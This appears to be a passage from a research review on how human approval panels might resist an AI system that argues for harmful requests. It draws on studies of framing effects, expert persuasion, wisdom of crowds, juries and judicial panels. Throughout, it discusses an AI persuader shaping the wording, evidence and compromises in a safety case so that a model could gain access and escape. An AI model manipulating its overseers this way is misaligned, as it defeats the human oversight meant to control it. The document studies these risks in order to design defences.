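The Wall Street article had the largest effect on both groups, as one would expect if policy experience mainly makes people harder to persuade in general, though the comparison is rough because the articles were about different subjects. If experience does work this way, a company would do better with two professionals than with one person from each group, but even two professionals would have had little protection against the Wall Street article.

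Their experience was also general, and few of them are likely to have specialized in railways or veterans' hospitals. So the study provides little evidence about how an engineer would respond to a claim about firewalls.

### Whether training in argument removes a shared weakness

Even when the facts are the same, people's judgments can depend on the order in which they read two cases, or on whether a choice is described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. If training in argument removed these weaknesses, a company could protect its panel by adding one well-trained reasoner. Academic philosophers are a good test because they have years of this training and often teach the examples that psychologists use.

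Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of moral dilemmas influenced philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they tried to eliminate the effect. They asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects to judge versions of the trolley problem. In one version, someone saves five people by switching a runaway boxcar onto a track where it will kill one, and in another, someone saves the five by pushing a man into its path. When the switch case came first, 24% of participants rated the two acts as equally bad or good, compared with 45% when it came second. The shift was about the same for philosophers as for the other participants.

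Wording had a larger effect. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save some of the people threatened by a disaster and a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. Among philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths and 32% when they were described as people saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

Half the participants had to wait fifteen seconds before answering and were told to consider other ways of describing the case, but this did not reduce either effect. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these specific problems or had already held a stable opinion about them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite a 2014 study in which intelligence analysts were more prone to this wording effect than college students.

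Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later tested five such effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. Overall the effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. One simple change of wording, between people "being saved" and a person "being killed", influenced laypeople but seemingly not philosophers. Wiegmann acknowledged that this result would not remain significant after correcting for the number of effects tested. The classic wording effect, which involves a choice between a certain option and a gamble, was the largest in the experiment and also influenced philosophers.

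An AI system that writes the case for a request controls both the order and the wording. It can report that a filter stops 98% of suspicious traffic, or that it lets 2% through. If nearly everyone finds the first description more reassuring, the effect adds to the correlation between approvers, and a philosopher on the panel wouldn't reduce it. But a trolley problem contains no premise that an expert could look up and find to be false. The experiments count against general training in argument as a safeguard, and leave open whether knowledge of the subject helps. (An engineer who knows how much suspicious traffic there is can work out that 2% is a lot.)

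### Experts who argued for months

The policy professionals changed their views after reading one article for a few minutes, but specialists and skilled generalists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament argued for four months and barely changed each other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on threats to humanity such as AI and nuclear war, and the others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about short-term political and economic questions.

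Participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and could win prizes for good ones, but they still disagreed widely about AI. According to a summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction (defined to include a fall in population below 5,000) by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

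In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Eleven, including nine superforecasters, were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The other eleven were experts who were worried that it might. Over eight weeks they read, made forecasts and talked. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on this and the worried group 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussion may have contributed little even to that fall, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4.

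Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain their disagreement. The sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with several steps, and they assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct.

These results don't show that such experts would resist an AI system's case for a harmful request. The experts heard both sides, and two equally good opposing cases could have cancelled each other out. Many had probably met the main arguments before. The study also had no control group.

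Although both sides stood firm, they weren't necessarily resisting bad arguments. Forecasts of 20% and 0.12% can't both be about right, so unless the better-founded side argued badly, the other side spent eight weeks resisting arguments that should have moved it. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they have little reason to fear being proved wrong soon.

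Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from experts. On this subject, the superforecasters had held out against people who were closer to the truth. These results don't settle the argument about extinction, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known outcomes, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

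Resistance to persuasion is also dangerous in an approver who already favours a request. Someone who thinks AI is harmless will approve dangerous requests without any persuasion, and a colleague's sound warning may not change their mind.

One result from the follow-up does favour a mixed panel. The researchers asked which events before 2030 would most change each participant's mind, and the two groups mostly gave different answers. The worried group's answers concerned progress in making AI systems safe, while the sceptics' had more to do with lethal technologies and AI systems actually seeking power. Evidence that would sway one group would therefore often not sway the other. However, these are participants' predictions about themselves. Both groups also said they would respond to an independent evaluator's finding on whether AI systems can copy themselves and avoid being shut down, so a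 persuader that could produce a reassuring test of that kind could use it on both.

### AI advisers that argue for the wrong answer

Experiments with factual questions come closer to an approver's problem, because researchers know which answer is right. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of the scientific consensus. Each participant judged claims about the disease as true or false, discussed each claim with GPT-4o, and judged it again. In some sessions a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. In others, two AI debaters argued for opposite answers.

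These are the results when a single adviser disagreed with the judge's first answer:

| Judge's first answer | Adviser | Mainstream judges who switched | Sceptical judges who switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 60.5% | 39.1% |
| Wrong | Right | 77.5% | 72.1% |

The sceptics were much harder to mislead than the mainstream judges and only slightly harder to correct, which is what a company wants in its approvers. This is surprising because the mainstream judges' general views agreed with the science. Those views evidently did not help them check a particular claim, and they may have been readier to trust an adviser that cited scientific sources. However, the evidence is thin, because each cell comes from 40 to 76 sessions, with several sessions per judge. In a statistical model of all the single-adviser sessions, the difference in accuracy between the two groups could have been due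 to chance (p = 0.11).

If judges were misled independently of each other, a wrong adviser would mislead both members of a pair 37% of the time for two mainstream judges, 24% for a mixed pair, and 15% for two sceptics. The mixed pair again falls between the uniform ones, but these overall figures can't show whether different claims misled the two groups.

Hearing an opposing debater made more difference to the judges' accuracy than their prior views did. After a debate, mainstream judges were right 71% of the time and sceptics 69%, compared with 56% and 64% after hearing one adviser. The second debater can give every approver, including those with no knowledge of the field, counterarguments that a specialist might already have known. OpenAI's rule that a team member must write a dissent to each safety case has the same purpose.

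Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, measured the effect of persuasion towards wrong answers against a control group. In their main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question, and earned money for being right. The control group worked alone. The others exchanged messages with a persuader, either a person who earned money for succeeding or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

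| Persuader | Correct when it argued for the right answer | Correct when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% right. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised accuracy by 12 points when arguing for the truth and lowered it by 15 when arguing against the truth. In a follow-up experiment, the model DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy by 8 points and lowered it by 17.5 in the same two conditions.

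People seem more open to truth than to falsehood once these numbers are adjusted for there being fewer wrong answers to correct than right answers to spoil. Claude's 12-point gain was about 41% of the wrong answers it could have corrected, while its 15-point loss was about 22% of the right answers it could have spoiled. Perhaps the people who would have been right alone often knew the answer, which made them harder to persuade. Liu and colleagues did not test that directly and leave the effect of existing knowledge to future research.

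Quiz takers did become warier of Claude after catching it in an error, which meant staying at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. They went along with Claude on 72.6% of questions before such an episode and 60.5% afterwards. Agreement with human persuaders showed no such drop. Over the ten questions, people became less likely to follow Claude to wrong answers, while their agreement with its right answers did not clearly change.

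Knowledge in one field may therefore give some protection in others, if it lets a person discover that the adviser is unreliable. An engineer who finds the gap in the filter has reason to doubt the paragraph on liability too, while the lawyer who found nothing wrong with the same document does not.

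## What forecasting and estimation crowds show about diversity

Much of the evidence that diverse groups judge better comes from estimates and forecasts. In a typical experiment, people guess a quantity independently, and a researcher averages the guesses. The average is usually closer to the truth than a typical guess, an effect called the *wisdom of crowds*. Because the researcher knows the right answer, they can measure how much more accurate a mixed group is than a uniform one. That comparison is missing for approval panels, so these crowds are the nearest well-studied substitute.

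### The diversity prediction theorem

Scott Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, gives an equation for such averages, which he calls the *diversity prediction theorem*:

squared error of the crowd's average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates

Suppose the engineer, the manager and the lawyer each estimate how many of 1,000 hostile connections a filter would let through. The right answer is 10, and they guess 6, 12 and 15. Their average is 11, so the crowd's squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 16, 4 and 25, which average 15. The squared distances from the group's average are 25, 1 and 16, so the variance is 14. The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance, or 15 − 14 = 1.

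The equation holds for any set of numbers. Each person's error is the difference between their estimate and the group's average, plus the difference between that average and the truth. When we square these errors and average them, the cross terms cancel out because the differences from the group's average add up to zero.

Page's example is seven analysts who predicted the first dozen picks in the 2005 American football draft. Their squared errors averaged 137.3 and the variance of their predictions was 102.9, so the squared error of the crowd's average prediction was the difference, 34.4. The best single analyst had a squared error of 75. Page concludes that diversity "matters just as much as individual ability".

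The equation is true of every group, accurate or not, so it can't show that adding different people makes a group more accurate. That would follow only if the variance could rise while the individual errors stayed the same, and a new member usually changes both. If an outsider's guess of 24 replaces the lawyer's guess of 15, the variance quadruples to 56, but the average individual error rises to 72, and the crowd's squared error goes from 1 to 16. The equation still holds (72 − 56 = 16), even though the more diverse group is much less accurate.

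Something similar happens with real forecasts. Nash (2014), in *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error*, proposed a model in which each judge sorts clues into those that point above the usual value and those that point below it. The more clues the judges sort wrongly, the more their guesses scatter, and the further their average falls short of an unusual true value. The model therefore predicts larger crowd errors when judges disagree widely, and Nash found strong support for this in 3,053 surveys of economists' judgments about the American economy. Approvers who disagree widely about a request may be finding it hard to judge.

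### Can diverse problem-solvers beat the best ones?

Page is better known for a bolder claim. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), he and Lu Hong argued that a group of competent people chosen at random can solve a hard problem better than a group of the best individuals.

Their main evidence is a computer simulation. Each of 2,000 points on a loop has a random height, and higher points stand for better solutions. Each simulated problem-solver has three step sizes, such as 4, 5 and 12. It checks the points those distances ahead one at a time, moves whenever it finds a higher one, and stops when none of its steps leads higher. In a group, the members take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can find a higher point.

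Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation with 1,320 possible problem-solvers in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). Nine random problem-solvers reached an average height of 94.82, while the nine best reached 92.53. The difference is only about 2%, but the random group did better on 97.6% of 1,000 landscapes. The best problem-solvers were too similar. On one landscape, all nine used steps of 4 and 12, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

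In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the simulation and a theorem that Hong and Page had published with it. The theorem assumes that no problem-solver always finds the best solution alone, that someone can improve on any solution short of the best, and that several copies of one problem-solver do no better than a single copy. It then compares two groups drawn from a pool with unlimited copies of each problem-solver. The random group is so large that it almost certainly contains every kind of problem-solver, while the "best" group consists of copies of the one best kind. Given the assumptions, the random group is bound to win. Thompson added that this is no guide to hiring, since employers don't choose from a pool of identical copies.

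She also reran the simulation with groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure. These groups did worse than a typical random group, so she attributed the benefit to randomness instead of diversity. Kuehn replied in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) that her mathematical criticisms were incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but that the discussion of randomness had considerable value.

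Grim and colleagues explain the simulation better. Hong and Page's measure counts the positions in which two lists of steps disagree, so 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 count as completely different even though they contain the same steps. When Grim and colleagues built groups to cover as many different steps as possible, those groups clearly beat random ones. Thompson seems to be right that the theorem adds little to its assumptions, and coverage seems to drive the simulation. Three approvers could likewise give different answers to every item on a personality questionnaire and still check the same parts of a document.

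The result also depends on the kind of problem the group faces. With random heights, doing well on one landscape doesn't predict doing well on the next, so the "best" problem-solvers are merely lucky. Grim and colleagues made the landscapes smoother by giving neighbouring points similar heights. The same problem-solvers then tended to do well across landscapes, as one would expect of real experts. Past a certain smoothness, the best group slightly outperformed the random one (0.760 against 0.756 in one comparison). On some of these landscapes, the random group won again when problem-solvers had 24 possible step sizes instead of 12.

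A company therefore has a good case for adding people like the engineer who caught last year's bad requests if that engineer is likely to catch the next one, but a better case for variety if the earlier catches were luck. The simulation can't show which is true of approvers. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which also replicates Hong and Page's models, concludes that the models provide no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) offers a theorem in the same style with the opposite conclusion.

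### Choosing people from different social groups

Hong and Page used "diversity" to mean differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions. According to the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, it did not necessarily mean differences in race, gender, age or life experience. Page still expected the two kinds of diversity to occur together often, because people's ways of thinking come from their training and experience.

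Stephanie de Oliveira and Richard Nisbett tested that expectation for numerical estimates in *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds* (2018). They showed that a small, socially mixed crowd can outperform a uniform one only if people's social group at least moderately predicts their estimates and the groups' average estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth.

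The last condition, called *bracketing*, is that the groups err in opposite directions. Suppose conservatives expect a candidate to win 50% of the vote and liberals expect 30%. An evenly mixed crowd would average 40%, which is exactly right if the candidate wins 40%. But if the candidate wins 60%, the mixed crowd is off by 20 points and a crowd of conservatives by only 10. When both groups err in the same direction, mixing them evenly gives an error halfway between theirs.

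In seven surveys, de Oliveira and Nisbett found that real judgment tasks rarely met these conditions. Participants estimated the score of a football game between rivals, the votes for presidential candidates and the ratings of two dozen books, among other things. The researchers then averaged the answers of crowds of eight, drawn from either one social group or several. According to the University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018), the mixed crowds were sometimes more accurate, but typically by a small margin. Members of the same social group already differed a good deal in how they judged.

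People expect much more from diversity than this. In a follow-up, *Overestimating the wisdom of socially diverse crowds*, de Oliveira Chen and Nisbett asked people which kind of crowd would be most accurate. Participants wrongly chose the diverse crowd 58% of the time for a primary election, 56% for a football game and 84% for attendance at a concert. The researchers also asked participants to guess how each social group had answered, then treated those guesses as the groups' real answers. Even then, mixed crowds did no better on the election or the game. For one candidate's vote share, the average error was 28.87 points for mixed crowds and 28.85 for uniform ones. We would expect such a tie if both imagined groups erred in the same direction. Mixing helped only for the concert, where it reduced the error by about a quarter. A company could therefore be right that its approvers' backgrounds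 affect their judgment and still gain nothing from combining different backgrounds.

De Oliveira and Nisbett do not claim that social background never affects judgment, and their crowds never interacted. (An experiment that *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* describes found more accurate prices in ethnically mixed markets, but there the traders could learn from one another's bids.)

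### Telling people to judge in different ways

In *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, Keck and Tang (2020) instead varied how people made their estimates. They asked 152 people to date forty historical events. They told one group to rely entirely on intuition and allowed seven seconds per question. Another group had unlimited time and instructions to think carefully about reasons and ignore first impressions. A control group had unlimited time and no instructions.

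The researchers then measured whether two people tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.18 for two analytical judges, 0.07 for two intuitive judges and 0.16 for two from the control group. For one analytical and one intuitive judge it was −0.03.

Averaging showed the benefit. These are the average errors, in years, of randomly formed crowds:

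| Crowd size | Analytical | Intuitive | No instructions | Half analytical, half intuitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 203 | 186 | 197 |
| 2 | 150 | 159 | 144 | 141 |
| 5 | 116 | 118 | 110 | 99 |
| 10 | 101 | 99 | 94 | 77 |
| 20 | 92 | 88 | 85 | 63 |
| 48 | 88 | 82 | 79 | 52 |

A mixed crowd of ten was more accurate than a uniform crowd of 48. But most of the gain from mixing came in crowds far larger than any likely panel. Mixed pairs were more accurate than analytical pairs by about 8 years, which could be chance, and more accurate than uninstructed pairs by only 3 years. With five people, the mixed crowd's advantage over the uninstructed crowd was about 10%.

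Two further experiments had similar results. In one, 98 people gave probabilities for the outcomes of 48 World Cup matches, and Keck and Tang compared these forecasts with bookmakers' odds. Errors correlated at 0.41 for mixed pairs, compared with 0.79 for analytical pairs, 0.83 for intuitive pairs and 0.90 for uninstructed pairs. In this experiment, even mixed pairs came closer to the odds than any type of uniform pair, with an average error of 13.9 percentage points against 16.8 to 18.5.

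In the other experiment, 3,695 people each estimated one person's weight from a photograph. Analytical judges were individually better, with an average error of 32 pounds against 39 for intuitive ones. But a mixed crowd of thirty was off by 20 pounds, compared with 27 for an analytical crowd and 33 for an intuitive one. If the analytical and intuitive crowds had always erred in the same direction, the mixed crowd's error would have been about 30 pounds, halfway between theirs, so they must often have erred in opposite directions. De Oliveira and Nisbett seldom found this bracketing between social groups.

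The contrast with demographic crowds is the most useful result here for anyone choosing approvers. Keck and Tang did not look for intuitive people and analytical people. They assigned the instructions at random, so each group contained the same mixture of personalities, and the difference in errors came from what people did. The experiments therefore don't show that a company would benefit from hiring one intuitive approver and one analytical one. As the research on need for cognition suggests, both might read an important document in much the same way. Asking two similar people to judge differently could achieve more than choosing two different people and letting both judge as they like. (How to give approvers different ways of reading a request is a matter of panel design.)

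The uninstructed judges' results support this reading. Their errors were nearly as correlated as the analytical judges' errors in the history experiment, and more correlated than any other group's in the football experiment. Any natural variety in their thinking did little to make their errors independent.

A company could copy the method only to a limited extent. With only two ways of judging, at least two members of a panel of three must judge the same way. With two analytical members and one intuitive member, the average correlation in the history experiment would be 0.04 instead of −0.03, although that is still well below 0.18. A seven-second guess is also a poor way to judge a safety case. Keck and Tang warn that in tasks such as formal logic, intuitive answers may be so inaccurate that adding them does harm. They also did not observe what the judges were thinking, so it is unclear whether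 the judges used different information, different rules or just different amounts of time.

### How different is different enough?

A study of twins gives some idea of how alike two people must be before their similarity reduces their accuracy. For *Genetically-diverse crowds are wiser* (2024), Barneron, Yaniv and colleagues recruited 602 participants across two studies, with average ages of about 12 and 16. Each twin alone estimated the number of candies in nine jars. The researchers then averaged the estimates of two people at a time, pairing everyone once with their own twin and repeatedly with strangers.

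Identical twins did worse with each other than with strangers, by 0.11 standard deviations in each study. Fraternal twins did not show this pattern. Same-sex fraternal twins did worse with each other by 0.06 standard deviations in the first study but better by 0.09 in the second. Further analysis found that identical twins' estimates were closer together, more correlated and less likely to fall on opposite sides of the right answer, which is consistent with the theory of crowds.

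Barneron and colleagues conclude that genetic diversity improves collective judgment, but their evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rests on the contrast between identical and fraternal twins, which was clear only in the second study. About half of the contrast in that study arose because fraternal twins did slightly better together than with strangers, which genetic diversity would not explain.

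The fraternal twins are more relevant to a company. They grew up in the same home at the same time and share on average half of their genetic variation, but they were different enough that separating them brought no reliable gain. Candidates for a panel nearly always differ more than fraternal twins do. The study is a good argument against a panel of near-copies, but it gives little reason to expect much from making ordinary colleagues more different.

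### Why experts' judgments correlate

People who differ may still agree because they see the same evidence. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model a judge as someone who combines several *cues*, or pieces of evidence. In their model, how strongly the cues correlate with one another is central to how strongly two judges correlate. The correlation between judges also depends on the number of cues, the weights the judges attach to them, how far the judges differentiate between cues, and how reliable the judges are.

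For example, suppose one approver relies only on the figures for unpatched flaws and another only on the description of the firewall. If the two cues correlate at 0.8 across requests and both approvers are perfectly consistent, their judgments also correlate at 0.8, even though their methods have nothing in common. If a fifth of the variance in each approver's judgments is random inconsistency, the correlation falls to 0.64, which is still high.

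This is a correlation between judgments, whereas Keck and Tang measured a correlation between errors. Competent judges ought to agree when the evidence is good, but the cues they rely on may all point to the same wrong answer. In the patch document, the figures, the diagram of the filter and the answers to objections all favour the connection, because one author selected them for that purpose. Approvers who weigh these parts differently will all reach the same answer. They can disagree usefully only if at least one of them has a cue that the system did not supply.

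### From estimates to consent

None of these crowds faced an opponent, and nobody chose the historical events or the jars of candy to push every guess in the same direction. Barneron and colleagues describe an estimate as the sum of the truth, a bias that judges share, and the judge's own random error. Averaging over many people removes the random errors but leaves the shared bias. An argument that persuades all the overseers creates a shared bias, so averaging their judgments would not remove its effect.

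Suppose the true chance that the internet connection lets a model escape is 8%. Before reading the persuader's document, one approver estimates 3% and another 13%. These estimates bracket the true value, so their errors cancel and the average is 8%. The document halves both estimates, to 1.5% and 6.5%. The approvers still disagree, but both estimates are now too low, so their errors no longer cancel and the average falls to 4%.

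Low average correlation is also less reassuring when a persuader can choose the question. Even with a correlation of −0.03 over forty historical events, several of those events could have badly misled both intuitive and analytical judges, and a persuader needs to find only one argument that does the same.

Consent also differs from averaging, where one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Under a unanimity rule, the outcome depends on the most worried approver. Suppose approvers consent whenever they think the chance of escape is below 5%, and the true chance is again 8%. A varied panel estimates 2%, 4% and 18%, and a uniform one estimates 6% three times. The varied panel's average is exactly right, while the uniform panel's is two points too low. But under a majority rule, the varied panel approves the harmful request and the uniform panel refuses it. Both panels refuse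 under a unanimity rule.

Now suppose the true chance is 4%, so the request should be approved, and every estimate is half what it was. The members of the uniform panel each estimate 3% and approve the request. The members of the varied panel estimate 1%, 2% and 9%, and the one at 9% blocks it. Their average is again exactly right, but the panel has refused a good request. A wide spread of estimates makes refusal more likely for good and bad requests alike, even if the spread is pure noise.

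Hong and Page's simulation resembles a unanimity rule more closely than the averaging experiments do. A simulated group escapes a bad solution if any one member can find a better one, just as a panel blocks a harmful request if any one member finds the flaw. Coverage is then the right thing to look for, as it was for the engineer, the manager and the lawyer who each knew a different field. But the simulated problem-solvers always recognize a better solution, and the problem doesn't change while they work on it. On a panel, an approver who objects may be mistaken, and a persuader can revise the request so that the flaw is somewhere else.

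## Juries and judicial panels: what happens when members confer

Most of the people in the studies so far judged alone, but approvers usually talk to one another. An engineer who spots the gap in the filter can warn the manager and the lawyer. But if the patch figures have persuaded her, she can pass the argument on, and her colleagues may find it more convincing from her than from the AI system that wrote it.

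Which effect matters more depends on the voting rule. The three specialists who each notice 90% of the flaws in their own field, and none in the others, approve every harmful request under a majority rule and 10% under a unanimity rule if they vote without talking. If they instead talk until they agree, and the one who saw the flaw convinces both colleagues 80% of the time and gives in the other 20%, the panel approves 28% of harmful requests under either rule. Discussion therefore makes the majority panel much safer but the unanimous panel nearly three times as likely to approve something harmful.

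When approval must be unanimous, a warning adds less safety than it seems to, because the member who gives it can already block the request. Discussion makes such a panel safer only when no member would have refused alone. For example, an engineer may know about a security gap but think that nothing can reach it, while a manager knows that one of the models in training has an account on the machine behind it. Each would approve the request alone, but both would refuse after sharing what they know.

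Researchers studying how a group's make-up affects its discussions have measured verdicts, accuracy or bias. None of the studies below tested a group against a persuader that needed every member's consent, so any conclusion about how well a group would resist one is an inference.

### Racially mixed mock juries

For *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, Sommers (2006) recorded the deliberations of 29 six-person mock juries in Michigan. Most participants were on jury duty at the time. Fourteen juries were all white, and fifteen had four white members and two black ones. The jurors watched a half-hour summary of a black man's trial for sexual assault, gave private verdicts, and then had up to an hour to agree.

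| Average per jury | Mixed | All white |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of deliberation | 50.7 | 38.5 |
| Case facts raised, out of 46 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Factual errors | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Errors that nobody corrected | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Items of missing evidence mentioned | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The differences in length (p = 0.07) and missing evidence (p = 0.06) could be due to chance, though the difference in length became clearer once Sommers accounted for how evenly each jury was split at the start.

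Most of the improvement came from the white jurors. In mixed juries they raised an average of 5.3 new facts each, compared with 4.3 in all-white juries, and made 0.7 errors instead of 1.2. They were also twice as likely to mention evidence missing from the trial, such as fingerprints. An approver reading the patch document likewise needs to notice what evidence is missing.

Mixed juries don't seem to have been better at catching mistakes. Going by the averages, members of both kinds of jury corrected about two-thirds of the errors. Mixed juries made fewer errors to begin with, perhaps because their members had followed the trial more closely, and so left fewer uncorrected.

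White jurors in mixed juries were also less likely to vote guilty in private votes taken before anyone had discussed the case (33.8%, compared with 50.5% of white jurors in all-white juries). They had seen the other jurors but had not heard their views. Sommers suspects that sitting with black jurors made them more anxious to avoid prejudice, and perhaps made them expect to justify their votes, but the experiment did not measure either. Sommers doubts that worry about prejudice would arise if the defendant were white, so if that worry caused the difference, the effect may not extend to a decision about a firewall.

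The experiment can't show that mixed juries reach better verdicts. Only one jury convicted, while 16 acquitted and 12 failed to agree, so the verdicts varied too little to compare. The people who scored the recordings could also see each jury's racial mix, although they didn't know what Sommers expected to find.

Amanda Bergold and Margaret Kovera later tested whether racially mixed juries are better at telling a strong case from a weak one, which is closer to what a panel needs to do. Bergold describes the study in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. In it, 433 black and white adults saw either a strong or a weak case against a defendant and deliberated in juries of four to seven. The mixed juries discussed the evidence at a more advanced level but were no better at distinguishing the strong case from the weak one. Since verdicts in both kinds of jury matched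 the strength of the evidence, the task may have been too easy to show a difference. Even so, a company that heard a more sophisticated discussion among its approvers could not assume that their decisions were better.

### Jury pools in Florida

Real verdicts vary with who is available to serve. In *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (2010; final version 2012), Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson examined more than 700 felony trials in two Florida counties. Chance largely determines who turns up for jury duty on a given day, so trials with and without black people in the jury pool should otherwise be similar.

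Juries from all-white pools convicted black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. When the pool had at least one black member, the gap disappeared. Those juries convicted about 71% of black defendants, compared with 81% for juries from all-white pools, and 73% of white defendants, compared with 66%. They were not simply more lenient, since they convicted white defendants more often.

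Discussion among jurors may not explain this result. A typical pool had about 27 people for six seats, so the black member often did not serve. The pool could still affect which white people ended up on the jury, because the lawyers on each side may remove some candidates, and a prosecutor who uses a challenge on a black candidate has one fewer to use on someone else. Anwar and colleagues found that all-white pools led to unequal treatment, which is strong evidence of shared bias. But they had no way to know which defendants were guilty, so they couldn't measure how often either kind of jury was right.

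### One judge who differs

In the United States, three judges usually hear a federal appeal and decide it by majority vote. Because courts assign the judges more or less at random, researchers can compare how judges vote when they sit with different colleagues.

In 2010 Christina Boyd, Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin compared male and female judges' votes in thirteen areas of law and found a consistent difference only in sex discrimination cases. Male judges were about ten percentage points less likely than female judges to side with the person alleging discrimination, but they did so more often when they sat with a woman than when they sat only with men. Jonathan Kastellec reported a stronger effect in affirmative action cases in 2013. Adding one black judge to a panel made it nearly certain that the panel would uphold the programme.

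Party has a similar effect, but in both directions. In *Are Judges Political?* (2006), Cass Sunstein and colleagues found that in many areas of law, Republican appointees voted more liberally when they sat with Democratic appointees, and a Democratic appointee who sat with two Republican appointees voted more conservatively. The exceptions included abortion and the death penalty, where judges differed by party but their colleagues' party made little difference, possibly because the judges held firm convictions.

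The lone judge's own shift is the more important half of this finding for a panel that needs unanimity. An approver with a veto can block a decision just by continuing to refuse, whereas a judge in the minority has to win over a colleague to change the result. But the Democratic appointee's votes suggest that lone members often give way.

Several things could explain a lone judge's influence. A female judge may tell her colleagues things about discrimination at work that they don't know. The majority may also bargain, softening its ruling so that the third judge will sign it. Or the majority may fear a written dissent, which could alert a higher court to a ruling that departs from the law.

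In 1998, Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller found some support for the last explanation. They studied cases in which legal doctrine favoured a government agency but the politics of the panel's majority favoured ruling against it. Panels drawn from one party upheld the agency 33% of the time, compared with 62% for panels with a member from the other party.

Boyd, Epstein and Martin considered their results consistent with the information explanation, since the effect appeared only in a subject on which women might know more. That pattern doesn't rule out the other explanations. Men and women showed no consistent differences in the other twelve areas, so a lone woman would have had no distinctive position there to bargain for or to defend in a dissent.

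A company that wants the same effect needs to know which explanation is right. If the lone judge's influence comes from information, the effect should also occur among approvers. If it comes from the threat of dissent, someone above the panel has to read the dissents and be able to overturn the decision. Bargaining could make things worse. If the AI system asks for a permanent internet connection, the engineer might agree to one week as a compromise, which may be long enough for a model to escape.

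### Markets in which nobody talks

People can also influence one another without talking, by seeing what others choose. *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles* (Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues, 2014) reports on 30 experimental stock markets of six traders each in Southeast Asia and North America. In the uniform markets, every trader belonged to the largest local ethnic group, while the mixed markets included at least one trader from an ethnic minority. The traders saw one another in a waiting room, then traded anonymously for real money from separate cubicles. They had all the information needed to calculate what the stocks were worth.

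Prices fitted the true values 58% better in the mixed markets. Traders in uniform markets were more willing to accept overpriced offers, and their prices were often less accurate than the answers they had given alone in an earlier test. Levine and colleagues conclude that people place too much confidence in the decisions of others from their own ethnic group and don't scrutinise them enough. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred that confidence from the trades rather than measuring it directly. The evidence that traders' errors were more correlated in uniform markets is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests, because the difference just misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

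A lawyer who sees an engineer's signature on an approval form may take it as a sign that the document is sound and read it less carefully. If the lawyer trusts the engineer's judgment a little less, the lawyer is more likely to read the document properly before signing.

The finance professor Jayanth Varma (2014), in *Ethnic diversity and price bubbles*, objected that the experiment had no markets made up entirely of minority traders. The mixed markets might have done better because minority members who train in finance are unusually able, rather than because of the mixture. Traders in the two kinds of market showed no difference in skill on the test before trading, which partly answers this objection. But the test was a questionnaire about prices, and it could have missed abilities that matter in live trading.

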